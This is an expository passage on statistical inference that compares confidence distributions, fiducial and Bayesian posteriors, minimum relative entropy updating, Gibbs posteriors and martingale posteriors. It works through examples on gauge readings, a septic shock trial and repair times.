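Hannig defends generalised fiducial distributions by their coverage. A statistician can also start from coverage and accept any distribution whose intervals have it, however anyone arrived at the distribution. Thornton and Xie (2020), in *Bridging Bayesian, frequentist and fiducial inferences using confidence distributions*, define a *confidence distribution* by two requirements:

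- For each data set, it is a distribution function over the parameter, a curve H(θ) that rises from 0 to 1.
- Over repeated samples, the height of the curve at the true value, H(θ₀), follows a uniform distribution between 0 and 1.

The second requirement produces the intervals. If H(θ₀) is uniform, it is below 0.95 in 95% of samples, so in those samples the true value lies below the point where the curve reaches 0.95. The same reasoning works at every level, so the points where the curve reaches 0.025 and 0.975 are the ends of a 95% confidence interval.

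One way to build the curve is to test one candidate value at a time. For each candidate, the statistician calculates a one-sided P value, the probability of a reading at least as high as the observed one if the candidate were the true value. For the gauge reading of 2.576 microns, this gives:

| Candidate for μ | One-sided P value | Two-sided P value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.12 |
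| 2.576 | 0.500 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.664 | 0.67 |
| 4.54 | 0.975 | 0.05 |

The one-sided P values form the confidence distribution, which is again N(2.576, 1). The confidence that μ lies between 1 and 3 microns is 0.664 − 0.058, or 0.61. The two-sided P values form a *confidence curve*, which peaks at the best estimate. The 95% interval contains all the candidate values of μ where the curve is higher than 0.05.

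The arithmetic is the same as in Fisher's fiducial formula, but the justification is different. Singh and Xie (2011), in a *Discussion* of a paper by Fraser, insist that a confidence distribution involves no fiducial reasoning. They see it as an estimate that uses a whole curve calculated from the data, where a point estimate uses one number and a confidence interval uses two. On this view the curve does not describe a random parameter, so nobody has to argue that the gauge's error has the same distribution after the reading as before.

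The method needs a pivot only for the parameter of interest. Suppose a laboratory measures 100 different parts twice each, with a gauge whose error variance σ² is unknown. The 100 true values are *nuisance parameters*, unknowns that affect the data but are not the object of the study. Take each reading's deviation from the average of its pair, square all the deviations and add them up. This sum divided by σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with 100 degrees of freedom, whatever the true values are. If the sum is 100, the 95% confidence interval for σ² runs from 0.77 to 1.35. Bayes' theorem with Jeffreys' rule applied to all 101 unknowns gives 0.41 to 0.61, which is centred on about half the right value. (A prior weight of 1/σ, with flat weights for the true values, repairs this.)

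Exact uniformity is impossible with counts, so Thornton and Xie use a pair of curves, one on each side of the ideal. For the drug trial with three recoveries out of ten, the two curves give the same two conflicting answers as Fisher's formula. A 95% interval that uses both curves runs from 0.07 to 0.65 and has coverage of at least 95%.

### The ANDROMEDA trial

In the septic shock trial described earlier, the death rates were 74/212, or 0.349, on the new strategy and 92/212, or 0.434, on the old one, so the estimated change is −0.085. Its standard error is

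√(0.349 × 0.651/212 + 0.434 × 0.566/212) = 0.047.

With this many patients, the estimate is close to normally distributed, so the confidence distribution for the true change is approximately normal, with mean −0.085 and standard deviation 0.047.

| Claim about the new strategy | Confidence |
|---|---|
| It lowers mortality by more than 10 percentage points | 0.37 |
| It lowers mortality by more than 5 percentage points | 0.77 |
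| It lowers mortality | 0.96 |
| It raises mortality | 0.04 |

In the slides of a 2020 talk, Reid analyses the same counts using the log odds ratio, which is zero if the two strategies are equally good. The 90% interval, from −0.688 to −0.030, excludes zero, but the 95% interval, from −0.751 to 0.034, includes it. A researcher would therefore report a benefit when using 90% intervals but no significant difference when using 95% intervals, and could avoid choosing a level by publishing the whole curve.

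In this trial, the 96% upper bound for the change in mortality was zero. The 0.96 is the long-run success rate of the procedure used to calculate the bound. If researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated a new bound each time, the true change would be below the bound in about 96% of the repetitions.

The share of treatments with results like this one that work can differ from 96%, because it depends on the base rate, the share of all tested treatments that work. Suppose that nine in ten of the treatments that reach such trials have no effect, and that one in ten lowers mortality by 8.5 percentage points. Among trials with exactly this result, only 36% of the treatments would be effective. If half of all treatments worked, 83% would be. The calculation is the same as for the screening test, but confidence leaves out the base rate on purpose. The Bayesian re-analysis mentioned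 earlier gave a probability close to 0.96 because its priors did not include a large share of useless treatments.

### When the parameter is curved

Where posteriors and fiducial distributions disagree, Lindley blamed the fiducial argument, but Fraser (2011), in *Is Bayes Posterior just Quick and Dirty Confidence?*, blames the posterior. Fraser takes a bound from the posterior, such as the value that the parameter exceeds with probability 90%, and checks how often the true value exceeds it over repeated samples. In a location model with a flat prior, it does so exactly 90% of the time. In most other models, exact agreement with confidence would require a prior that changes with the data, as in Lindley's waiting-time example. The posterior is still a good approximation to confidence if the model is nearly linear in the parameter, but it can be misleading if the model is strongly curved.

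One of Fraser's examples uses two readings, distributed as N(θ₁, 1) and N(θ₂, 1), to infer the distance ρ = √(θ₁² + θ₂²). For instance, a drilled hole might be θ₁ microns off target horizontally and θ₂ vertically, and its measured position exactly 5 microns from the target. A flat prior over the plane gives a circular posterior centred on the measured position, with a 54% probability that the true distance exceeds 5 microns. The confidence that it does is only 46%.

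The curvature of the circle causes this. A hole that is actually 5 microns off will measure more than 5 microns off 54% of the time, because a sideways error in either direction adds to the distance. A good method should therefore adjust the measured distance downwards. The flat prior instead centres the distribution for the true position on the measured one, which moves the estimated distance further out.

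Fraser finds that the posterior's lower bounds are correct less often than claimed at every level and every true distance. At a true distance of 5 microns, the 50% bound is correct 42% of the time. That bound never falls below 1.18 microns, even if the hole measures exactly on target, so it is never correct for holes closer than that. The error is larger in more dimensions, as Reid shows with an example from Charles Stein. With ten directions and a true squared distance of 25, the measured squared distance averages 35 and the posterior mean averages 45.

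Anyone who treats confidence as ordinary probability runs into the same trouble. The natural confidence distribution for the two coordinates together is the same round cloud, so adding up its confidence beyond 5 microns gives 54%, not the 46% that comes from the distance itself. In a *Rejoinder* (2011) to the published replies, Fraser concludes that a distribution for several parameters at once is "inherently a contradiction". (The false confidence theorem is a more general result about distributions that often give high probability to false claims.)

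### The replies to Fraser

In another *Discussion* of the paper, Robert (2011) answers that credible intervals were never meant to have correct coverage. They are correct relative to the prior and the observed data, and Robert calls the exact match in location models a coincidence.

This answer works well for someone with a genuine prior. It is much weaker for someone using a default prior, whose best defence is that their intervals perform well over repeated samples, as the example of the 22 students showed. A seemingly harmless flat prior over the plane implies that the hole is probably further away than its measured distance, which nobody who chose that prior for lack of knowledge meant to claim.

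Robert is more convincing about another of Fraser's examples, in which a reading is N(θ, 1) and θ is known not to be negative. With a flat prior above zero, every posterior lower bound is above zero, so the bound is always wrong if θ is exactly zero. Even at θ = 1, the 50% bound is correct only 38% of the time. But the confidence method ignores the limit on θ. After a reading of −2, it gives a confidence of 0.02 that θ is above zero, although θ cannot be below zero. Fraser admits only to "mild discomfort" about this. Robert is happy that the posterior takes account of the limit, and most people who had to act on the reading would agree.

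Zhang (2011), also in a *Discussion* of the paper, sees the ignored limit as an example of a broader problem, that correct coverage does not make a method good. A statistician could get exactly 95% coverage by ignoring the data and reporting the whole line 95% of the time and an empty set otherwise, but the reports would be useless.

Zhang also gives a less extreme example, which can be illustrated with numbers. Suppose θ is either 0 or 1, and the reading is centred on θ with a standard deviation of 10 if θ is 0 and 0.1 if θ is 1. After a reading of 1.05, the 90% confidence set contains both values because the reading is unremarkable under either, even though it is about 90 times as probable if θ is 1. A better method would exclude 0 for readings this close to 1 and restore the coverage by including 0 for a few more of the extreme readings. The standard construction doesn't do this because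 it tests each value of θ separately, without using the likelihood to compare it with the alternatives.

Wasserman (2011), in *Frasian Inference*, sides with Fraser and gives examples with infinitely many unknowns. In one, the task is to estimate a whole distribution function without assuming its shape. With 100 observations, a band of ±0.136 around the observed proportions contains the entire true curve in at least 95% of samples. The usual Bayesian method starts from a prior called a Dirichlet process, and the coverage of its 95% band can be arbitrarily close to zero for some true curves.

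Wasserman also shows how to keep a prior and still guarantee coverage when predicting the next observation. To decide whether a possible value belongs in the 95% range, the method adds it to the data, fits the Bayesian model, and calculates how probable the model makes each observation. It excludes the value only if it ranks among the least probable 5%. The real next observation is equally likely to have any rank, so the guarantee holds even if the prior and the model are wrong. A bad prior only makes the range wider. The method gives a range for one observation, not a distribution for the parameter.

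### Priors with nearly correct coverage

In *On Formulae for Confidence Points Based on Integrals of Weighted Likelihoods*, Welch and Peers (1963) worked out how closely one-sided Bayesian intervals approximate confidence intervals when there is one parameter. With n observations and an arbitrary smooth prior, the coverage of these intervals differs from the stated level by an amount that shrinks like 1/√n. With Jeffreys' prior, which is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, the difference shrinks like 1/n.

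This result comes from converting the posterior probability that the parameter is below its true value to a normal score z. The intervals have correct coverage at every level exactly when z follows N(0, 1) over repeated samples. In large samples, the prior mainly shifts the average of z, and a prior proportional to the square root of the Fisher information brings this average to zero. At the next level of accuracy, the variance of z must also equal one. A single prior can meet both conditions only if the slope of the log-likelihood has the same skewness at every value of the parameter.

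The choice of prior affects coverage, as shown by lamps that burn out at a constant rate. With a flat prior on the failure rate, the 95% upper bound covers the true rate 97.3% of the time after 10 lamps and 95.9% after 100. Jeffreys' prior is 1/rate here, and its coverage is exactly 95% because changing the rate only shifts the logarithms of the lifetimes. For a correlation, the match is very close but not exact, which is why the two intervals for the 22 students differed only in the third decimal place.

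Welch and Peers stress that their weights are not prior probabilities. They even consider weights that change with the level of the interval, which improve the coverage further but could not express anyone's beliefs. Reid adds that when there are several parameters, the prior has to suit the one of interest, and a single prior suits more than one of them only in very special cases. For the drilled hole, the flat prior gives exact coverage for each coordinate but not for the distance from the target. Dividing the weight at each point by that distance lowers the probability of a distance above 5 microns from 54% to 46%, in line with the confidence, but the intervals for the coordinates then lose their exact coverage.

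### Whether confidence can serve as belief

Neyman held that a computed interval either covers the true value or does not, so the 95% no longer applies to it. Lee (2026) objects in *Either a Confidence Interval Covers, or It Doesn't (Or Does It?)* that nobody reasons this way about a patient who has tested positive. The patient in the screening test described earlier either has the disease or does not, but a doctor will still say the probability of disease is 15%. Lee concludes that we may also attach a probability to a computed interval and treat that probability as a forecast from the model.

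Lee is right that an event can have a useful probability after it has happened. But the doctor's 15% takes account of the positive result, while coverage does not take account of the observed data. Coverage corresponds to the share of all people tested who get a correct result, which is 95%. A doctor who quoted 95% to a patient with a positive result would be badly wrong, because most positive results come from healthy people.

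Some authors propose using confidence as a measure of belief. *Popper's falsification and corroboration from the statistical perspectives* (2020) presents confidence as an alternative to Bayesian probability that needs no prior. Schweder and Hjort (2016), in *Confidence, likelihood, probability*, describe the confidence level as the degree of belief a rational person would have that the observed interval contains the true value. They accept that such beliefs do not follow the ordinary rules of probability.

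In a well-known example, two observations are drawn uniformly from an interval of length 1 centred on θ. They fall on opposite sides of θ half the time, so the interval between them is a valid 50% confidence interval for θ. But two observations on the same side of θ are never more than 1/2 apart, so if they are further apart than that, the interval is certain to cover θ.

| Distance between the observations | How often the interval between them covers θ |
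|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11% |
| 0.3 | 43% |
| 0.5 or more | 100% |

Observations are more than 1/2 apart in a quarter of samples. If someone offered even odds on coverage for every sample, a gambler who bet on coverage only in those samples would win every bet.

A distribution can meet both requirements in the definition of a confidence distribution and still fail in this way. An example is the confidence distribution for θ based only on the midpoint of the two observations. For observations of 3.2 and 3.9, its density is a triangle from 3.05 to 4.05. But θ must be within 1/2 of both observations, so it lies between 3.4 and 3.7, and the triangle puts 49% of its confidence outside that range.

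The remedy is to compare the sample only with others in which the observations are equally far apart. The distance between the observations has the same distribution whatever θ is, so it gives no information about where θ lies, but it does show how precise the sample is. Among samples with a distance of 0.7, the midpoint is uniform within 0.15 of θ. The confidence distribution is therefore uniform from 3.4 to 3.7, and the central 50% interval runs from 3.475 to 3.625. Welch and Peers show that, for any location model, the flat weight gives exactly correct coverage if one holds the differences between the observations fixed, as Fisher had recommended in 1934.

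Bowater objects more generally that coverage describes a *reference class*, a collection of cases that includes data nobody observed, and so does not directly concern the data in hand. Conditioning on the distance between the observations makes the class more relevant, but with a single gauge reading, only the reading itself is left to condition on. In his rejoinder, Fraser imagines an oracle who knows the true values in a long series of cases and finds that confidence statements are always correct at the stated rate. The oracle could also sort the cases by reading. If the parts come from the bin in which the true excesses follow N(0, 4), the 95% confidence interval covers the true value for 97% of the parts that read 0 but only 80% of those that read 6.

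The complaint shows that good coverage alone does not justify belief, but coverage still matters, because checking it exposed the flat prior's faulty bounds for the drilled hole. Confidence is a reasonable guide to belief when the reader knows little about the parameter and no visible feature of the sample suggests that it is more or less reliable than other samples. A doctor who knows how often treatments like the one in the ANDROMEDA trial succeed should take that into account rather than adopt the confidence of 0.96 as a degree of belief.

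### Belief after a claim and belief after all the data

In *No prior over nuisance parameters is required for credible intervals*, Ritmeester (2026) looks for a position between the two schools by asking how much a person has seen when they form a belief.

| Kind of 95% set | When a 95% belief is justified |
|---|---|
| Bayesian credible set | After seeing the set and all the data |
| Ritmeester's set | After seeing the set, but not necessarily after seeing all the data |
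| Confidence set | In general, only before seeing either |

The uniform example fits the last row. Someone who knows only that a statistician will report the interval between the two observations should be 50% sure that it covers θ. Once they see that the interval runs from 3.2 to 3.9, they should be certain that it does.

Ritmeester's method uses Bayes' theorem but conditions on a chosen summary of the data instead of the full data set. If the summary's distribution depends only on the parameter of interest, only that parameter needs a prior. For the drilled hole, the measured distance is such a summary. If an engineer gives every true distance equal prior weight and learns only that the hole measured 5 microns off, they should assign a 46% probability to the true distance being more than 5 microns. They don't need an opinion about the direction of the error. The 46% no longer holds if the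 engineer then learns that the hole measured to the left and knows that this drill almost always errs to the right.

The method also turns any significance test into a *Bayes factor*, the number by which a result multiplies the odds on a hypothesis. If the test rejects, the factor is its *power* (the chance of rejecting when the effect is real) divided by its false alarm rate. For a test with 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate, that is 16. By Bayes' theorem, this factor is correct for a reader who learns only that the test rejected, while a reader who also sees that the P value was only just below 0.05 should multiply the odds by about 2.7, if the test is an ordinary one-sided test of a normal mean against one specific alternative.

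Ritmeester points out that analysts routinely ignore information. Someone studying the number of car crashes usually looks at the total and leaves out most of what the records contain. The method justifies this without assuming anything about the prior for what was left out, but it still needs a prior on the parameter of interest, so it would not satisfy Fisher. It can also waste information. When observations are known only to lie between −1 and 1, its 95% intervals for the mean in large samples are 49% wider than frequentist intervals based on the same inequality, and at least twice as wide as those from a full Bayesian analysis. In small samples they are narrower than the frequentist intervals, because the prior on the mean adds information.

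## Updating through entropy, a loss function or predictions

Bayes' theorem requires a prior and a likelihood, and it treats the data as certain. Three other methods relax these requirements. Minimising relative entropy allows for information that is less definite than an observed value. A Gibbs posterior replaces the likelihood with a loss function. A martingale posterior comes from predictions of future observations and needs neither a prior nor a likelihood. All three methods reproduce the ordinary posterior in some cases, so each could be a generalisation of Bayes' theorem or a different rule that sometimes gives the same result.

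### Changing beliefs as little as possible

The bookmaker in the earlier example gave rain a probability of 0.5, and a cancelled match a probability of 0.8 if it rained. Suppose the bookmaker also gives cancellation a probability of 0.3 if it stays dry. At night the bookmaker glances out of the window, sees what may be a wet street, and raises the probability of rain to 0.7. Conditionalisation does not cover this case, because the glance has not made anything certain. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed keeping the two conditional probabilities and averaging them with the new weights. With E for rain and H for cancellation, *Jeffrey's rule* gives

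P_new(H) = P(H | E) P_new(E) + P(H | not E) P_new(not E) = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65,

up from 0.55.

This rule follows from a more general one. *Relative entropy*, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a new distribution q has moved from an old one p:

D(q, p) = Σ q log(q / p),

where the sum runs over all the possibilities. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The method is to write down what the new distribution has to satisfy, and then to choose the distribution with the smallest D among all those that satisfy it.

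For the bookmaker, D is the sum of two parts. The first depends only on how far the probability of rain has moved, and the glance fixes it at 0.082. The second is an average of how far the conditional probabilities have moved, so it is zero if they stay at 0.8 and 0.3. Also lowering the 0.8 to 0.7 would raise D to 0.102, and nothing in the glance would justify that change.

If the bookmaker becomes certain of rain, the same calculation gives cancellation a probability of 0.8, which is the old conditional probability, in agreement with Bayes' rule. The method also applies to the gauge. Each possibility is a pair of a true excess and a displayed reading, and the display shows 2.576. Pairs with any other reading get probability zero, the closest distribution keeps the proportions among the rest, and the N(0, 4) prior becomes N(2.06, 0.8). Giffin shows that Bayes' rule and Jeffrey's rule are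 both special cases of this method, which can also process an expected value along with data. For example, if a laboratory with the N(0, 4) prior learns only that the mean of its distribution should be 1, the closest distribution is N(1, 4).

The updated probabilities depend on the choice of distance. If the bookmaker minimised the sum of squared differences instead, they would give cancellation a probability of only 0.65 after becoming certain of rain.

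The bookmaker has to supply the 0.7, and the calculation doesn't check whether a glance at a dark street justified it. The order in which the information arrives can also change the result. Suppose a friend at the club persuades the bookmaker that the probability of cancellation should be 0.5.

| Order of updating | Final probability of rain | Final probability of cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| Rain to 0.7, then cancellation to 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
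| Cancellation to 0.5, then rain to 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Both at once | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Giffin discusses when to process such requirements one at a time and when to process them together. If the bookmaker still believes both figures, only the last row satisfies both. If the later figure is meant to replace the earlier figure, one of the other rows is right.

The result is stranger when the information is about a conditional probability. Suppose the bookmaker learns that new drains have cut the probability of cancellation in the event of rain from 0.8 to 0.5. The closest distribution that fits this also lowers the probability of rain, from 0.5 to 0.44, even though drains do not affect the weather. This happens because the change from 0.8 to 0.5 adds less to the total distance between the distributions when rain is less likely. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen published a puzzle of this kind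 in 1981. The bookmaker can avoid the result by also requiring the probability of rain to stay at 0.5, but must then use some other method to decide which beliefs the news should not change.

Minimum relative entropy generalises Bayes' rule. It gives the same posterior when the data are certain, and it also covers cases where Bayes' rule does not apply. Like Bayes' rule, it needs a starting distribution, so it does not avoid the objections to priors.

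### Merging a prior with a likelihood

In *Bayesian Posteriors Without Bayes' Theorem*, Hill and Dall'Aglio (2012) derive the posterior from a different optimisation, without using conditional probabilities. They rescale the likelihood to total one, then treat it and the prior as two distributions to merge. An event with probability P carries −log₂ P bits of *Shannon information*, so rarer events carry more. They add the information an event carries under the prior to the information it carries under the rescaled likelihood. Any merged distribution loses some of this total, and they choose the one whose largest loss over all events is smallest. The solution is the product of the prior and the likelihood, rescaled to total one, which is the Bayesian posterior.

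In the screening test, the prior gives disease a probability of 0.01. The rescaled likelihood of a positive result gives it 0.90/0.95, or 0.947.

| Merged distribution | Probability of disease | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two | 0.48 | 5.7 bits |
| Bayesian posterior | 0.15 | 4.0 bits |

The posterior also solves two related problems. One requires that if the prior times the likelihood is twice as large for one value as for another, the merged distribution must make the first value twice as probable. This is close to stating Bayes' theorem as a requirement. Adding the two amounts of information has a similar effect, because adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Someone who doubted that a prior and a likelihood should be multiplied would have little reason to accept either criterion.

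Treating a likelihood as a distribution also fails when its integral is infinite. After one lamp has burned out, the likelihood has a finite integral over the lamp's failure rate but an infinite integral over its mean lifetime. The derivation therefore works only with the failure rate, while Bayes' theorem with a proper prior works with either quantity.

Hill and Dall'Aglio also let the prior and the likelihood have different weights, in which case the solution differs from the Bayesian posterior. If the prior has twice the weight of the likelihood, the solution uses the square root of the likelihood, and the probability of disease after a positive test is 4% instead of 15%.

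### A loss function in place of the likelihood

A likelihood requires a model for the whole distribution of the data, even if only one feature of that distribution matters. Suppose a workshop has timed five repairs, which took 1, 2, 4, 7 and 11 days. It wants to know the median time for such repairs but doesn't know the shape of the distribution.

Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, proposed a method for such cases twelve years before their work on the Doob fiducial distribution. They define the parameter as the value θ with the smallest average loss over the population. For a median, the loss from an observation x is the distance |θ − x|. The data then enter through the loss:

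π(θ | x₁, …, xₙ) ∝ exp{−w Σ l(θ, xᵢ)} π(θ).

Here π(θ) is a prior, l is the loss, and the *weight* w is a positive number that sets how much the data count relative to the prior. The result is called a *Gibbs posterior*.

For the five repairs, the total distance is 15 if θ is 4 days, 16 if it is 5 and 18 if it is 7. With a weight of 1 and a flat prior, a median of 4 days is therefore e¹ ≈ 2.7 times as probable as one of 5 days and e³ ≈ 20 times as probable as one of 7.

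Bissiri and colleagues derive the formula by choosing the new distribution that minimises the sum of two penalties, the expected loss on the data under that distribution and a measure of how far it has moved from the prior. They prove that the second penalty must be relative entropy if processing two observations together is to give the same result as processing them one after the other. Bissiri and Walker had already reported a similar result for a broad family of distance measures in *On Bayesian learning from Bernoulli observations* (2009).

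A small example shows why other measures fail. Suppose θ has two possible values, equally probable at first, and each of two observations adds a loss of 0.5 to the second value and none to the first. With relative entropy, the first value gets a probability of 0.731 whether the observations arrive separately or together. With half the chi-squared distance, a common alternative based on squared differences, it gets 0.742 if they arrive separately and 0.750 if they arrive together.

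Ordinary Bayesian updating is the case with *logarithmic* loss, l(θ, x) = −log f(x | θ), and a weight of 1. The exponential then cancels the logarithm, and the formula becomes Bayes' theorem. For the gauge, the logarithmic loss is (x − μ)²/2 plus a constant.

The method can save a lot of modelling. Bissiri and colleagues looked for genetic markers that affect survival among 918 patients with colon cancer. A full Bayesian analysis would need a model of how the underlying death rate changes over time, which they didn't want to estimate. They instead used a loss that depends only on the order in which patients died.

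The derivation assumes that a valid update exists and depends only on the prior and the loss. Someone who has a likelihood can accept this easily. The workshop has less reason to accept it, because without a model it has no probability for the data under each possible median, and so no joint distribution to condition. The betting argument for conditionalisation doesn't apply either, since the workshop has no old conditional probabilities to keep. Bissiri and colleagues insist that their update is not an approximation to anything. I would therefore call the formula a generalisation of Bayes' theorem, but one with a separate justification whenever the loss is not logarithmic.

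### Setting the weight

The weight has no natural value unless the loss comes from a probability model. If the workshop keeps the weight at 1 and uses a flat prior from 0 to 20 days, its conclusions depend on the units it uses to record repair times.

| Unit | Probability that the median is between 2 and 7 days | Probability that the median is above 5 days |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| Days | 0.97 | 0.18 |
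| Hours | more than 0.999 | about 2 in 100 billion |

Changing from days to hours makes every distance 24 times larger, which has the same effect as raising the weight from 1 to 24. A change of units does not affect an update by Bayes' theorem, because it multiplies the likelihood by the same constant for every θ.

The consistency requirement does not determine how much weight to give the loss relative to the prior, since any weight satisfies it as long as the person keeps using it. *Correcting Predictions for Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2019) accordingly treats the update as valid for any positive value of the constant that balances the two. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) stresses that the loss must be calibrated against the prior for the result to keep its meaning as a probability.

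Bissiri and colleagues offer several ways to choose the weight and do not recommend one above the others. One is to make the prior and a single observation have the same expected loss before the data arrive. For squared error and a normal prior, this gives the same weight as a normal likelihood, 1/(2σ²), where σ² is the variance of the observations. With a flat prior, it gives a weight of zero and the data have no effect, so Bissiri and colleagues advise against using it in that case. Another way is to judge how many earlier observations the prior is worth. A third is to give the weight its own prior.

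They also suggest choosing the weight so that the result matches a confidence interval. The true median lies between the second-shortest and fourth-shortest of five repair times in 62.5% of samples, whatever the shape of the distribution. For the workshop, that interval is 2 to 7 days, and a weight of about 0.13 per day gives it a probability of 0.625. The same weight gives the range from the shortest to the longest time, 1 to 11 days, a probability of 0.92, close to its confidence level of 0.94. The workshop gets a usable answer, but the spread of the resulting distribution comes from the confidence interval.

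In large samples, the weight that gives correct coverage for a median is twice the population's density at the median. The workshop would have to estimate that density, although it had hoped to avoid modelling the distribution.

The choice can matter a great deal. In an analysis of election results in the southern United States, Bissiri and colleagues tried two versions of a calibration rule and obtained weights of 0.0036 and 0.0012. Tripling the weight cubes the factor by which the data change the odds, so evidence of 10 to 1 becomes 1,000 to 1. Bissiri and colleagues nevertheless describe the weight as quite stable.

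### Simulating the observations nobody has seen

The Doob fiducial distribution described earlier treats uncertainty about a parameter as uncertainty about unseen observations. Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021) had already built a more general method on this idea in *Martingale posterior distributions*. Draper and Guo (2023) point out in *Discussion of Martingale Posterior Distributions* that a central idea of a 1922 paper by Fisher was that a parameter is something the full set of observations would reveal.

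Fong and colleagues call their procedure *predictive resampling*:

1. Choose a rule that turns the observations so far into a probability distribution for the next one.
2. Draw the next observation from that distribution and add it to the data.
3. Repeat the second step until the quantity of interest, such as the mean, has settled down, and record its value.
4. Go back to the real data and start again, several thousand times.

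The recorded values form the *martingale posterior*.

Doob's 1949 result connects this procedure with Bayes' theorem. If the future data are simulated from a Bayesian forecast, the procedure gives back the ordinary posterior. For example, the laboratory's posterior after a reading of 2.576 is N(2.06, 0.8). Its forecast for a second reading of the same part is N(2.06, 1.8), whose variance is the posterior variance plus the variance of the gauge's error. The second reading would move the laboratory's estimate by an amount with variance 0.36 and leave a posterior variance of 0.44, and these add up to 0.8. Each further simulated reading lowers the posterior variance and raises the variance of the estimate by the same amount. After infinitely many readings, the estimate settles on a single value. Over many simulations, these values follow N(2.06, 0.8), the same distribution as the laboratory's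 posterior after the first reading.

The estimate in this simulation is a *martingale*, a sequence whose expected next value always equals its present value. Fong and colleagues keep this property but do not require the forecasts to come from a prior and a likelihood. They require each forecast to equal the average of the possible next forecasts. This guarantees that the simulation converges and that simulated observations do not shift the forecast on average.

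### The Bayesian bootstrap

The simplest forecasting rule draws the next observation from those seen so far, each with equal probability. For the repair times 1, 2, 4, 7 and 11, the first simulated repair takes 7 days with probability 1/5. If it does, there are two 7s among six values, and the next repair takes 7 days with probability 1/3. As the simulation continues, each value's share of the simulated population settles at a random level, with every division into five shares equally likely. Donald Rubin introduced this method, the *Bayesian bootstrap*, in 1981.

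The simulated means have centre 5, the average of the data, and variance

Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n(n + 1)) = 66/30 = 2.2,

so their standard deviation is 1.48 days. Efron's better-known bootstrap also draws from the observed values, but it draws only five at a time and never updates the forecast.

| Method | Standard deviation for the mean repair time |
|---|---|
| Bayesian bootstrap | 1.48 |
| Efron's bootstrap | 1.62 |
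| Textbook standard error | 1.82 |

The differences are noticeable with five observations, where the Bayesian bootstrap gives the most confident answer, but they shrink as the sample grows. Draper and Guo argue that Efron's bootstrap is a form of Bayesian inference with a prior that carries almost no information, and they find the approximation good even with 25 observations.

The workshop can use the same simulation for other quantities without setting a weight or making any other choice. For example, the probability that the median is above 5 days is 0.31. If the workshop will carry out only 50 such repairs, it can stop each simulation at 50, and the standard deviation for the mean falls to 1.41.

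However, the simulated repairs never take 3 days or longer than 11 days, so the workshop would be certain that such repairs are impossible. Fong and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty with continuous data and develop smoother forecasting rules for such data. The workshop then has to decide how smooth the forecasts should be and how heavy their tails are, which are the kinds of judgement that a likelihood requires.

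### Is a forecast a prior in disguise?

*Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales* (2025) explains that the martingale posterior is the same as a standard Bayesian posterior when the forecasting rule treats the observations as *exchangeable*, meaning that their order doesn't affect their joint probability. The condition of Fong and colleagues also allows forecasts that are not exchangeable, so they call their method a generalisation of traditional Bayesian inference. This is mathematically correct, but they accept that they lose the usual coherence of belief updating outside the traditional case. Someone who cares about that coherence will see the method as an alternative to Bayes' theorem.

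The Royal Statistical Society held a discussion meeting on the paper in December 2022, and several published comments take up this point. Rossell, in another *Discussion of Martingale Posterior Distributions*, argues that the framework is not free of priors, because running Bayes' theorem backwards always recovers one. In one of Rossell's examples, the recovered prior is centred on the sample mean. In the gauge example, the prior is likewise centred on the reading. For a reading of 2.576, the Doob fiducial distribution is N(2.576, 0.645), which implies a prior of N(2.576, 1.8).

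*Post-Corrected Raw-Score Martingale Posterior Sampling for von Mises-Fisher Models* (2026) uses "prior-free" in the weaker sense that nobody specifies an explicit prior for the model's parameter. Rossell's objection does not refute that claim, but the recovered prior still shows that the extra confidence in the gauge example amounts to using the reading more than once.

Catalano, Fasano and Rebaudo raise a related problem in *A discussion of “Martingale posterior distributions” by Fong, Holmes and Walker*. With some forecasting rules, the answer from a finite sample depends on the order of the data, even if the order means nothing. Fong and colleagues suggest averaging the forecasts over perhaps ten random orderings. This reduces the dependence, but two analysts who shuffle the data differently can still get slightly different answers.

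Statisticians also disagree about whether a forecast or a prior is easier to specify. Fong and colleagues prefer forecasts because they concern things people can observe, while a parameter may have no meaning outside the model. Rossell has often found priors easier. In regression, people can usually say how much of the variation they expect a model to explain, and a statistician can turn that into a prior, but they may find a full forecast less intuitive. Rossell adds that an infinite sample does not always remove the uncertainty. For example, some uncertainty about a regression's coefficients can remain if the model gains new terms as the data grow.

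### Whether the simulated future has the right spread

*Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence* (2026) shows that the martingale condition fixes the mean of the posterior but not its variance, which affects forecasts of more than one step. For example, two doctors can both satisfy the condition and give the next patient a 30% chance of recovering on a new drug, yet disagree about the next two patients. One doctor is sure that the cure rate is 30% and gives them a 9% chance of both recovering. The other is unsure of the rate, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, and gives them an 11% chance.

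*Bayes with No Shame* (2026) distinguishes forecasts that are consistent with a single prior from forecasts that are a martingale under the forecaster's own probabilities. Forecasters whose forecasts have the second property find nothing to correct when they judge them by those probabilities, but the forecasts can still be wrong about the world.

*Concentration and Calibration in Predictive Bayesian Inference* (Frazier and Wang, 2026) proves that in large samples the spread of the posterior depends entirely on the forecasting rule. Frazier and Wang also ran a simulation, with 500 data sets for each setting, in which they estimated a population mean using normal forecasts. The 95% intervals contained the true mean only 71% to 75% of the time when the forecasts were too narrow, and always contained it when the forecasts were too wide.

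The variance of the forecasts has this effect because each simulated observation moves the mean in proportion to its distance from the present mean. If the simulated observations have half the true variance, so does the posterior for the mean, and the coverage of a 95% interval in large samples is

2Φ(1.96 × √0.5) − 1 = 0.83,

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The centre of the forecast can be exactly right and the interval will still be too short.

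Wang, Fong and Frazier (2026), in *Bagged Martingale Posteriors*, propose fixing this by drawing many new data sets from the original one, as in Efron's bootstrap, and starting some of the simulations from each. The final distribution then includes both the variation between data sets and the variation in the simulated futures. In the example with half the true variance, the total is now one and a half times the true variance, and coverage rises to about 98%. If the forecasts were already right, the total is twice the true variance and the intervals are 41% too long.

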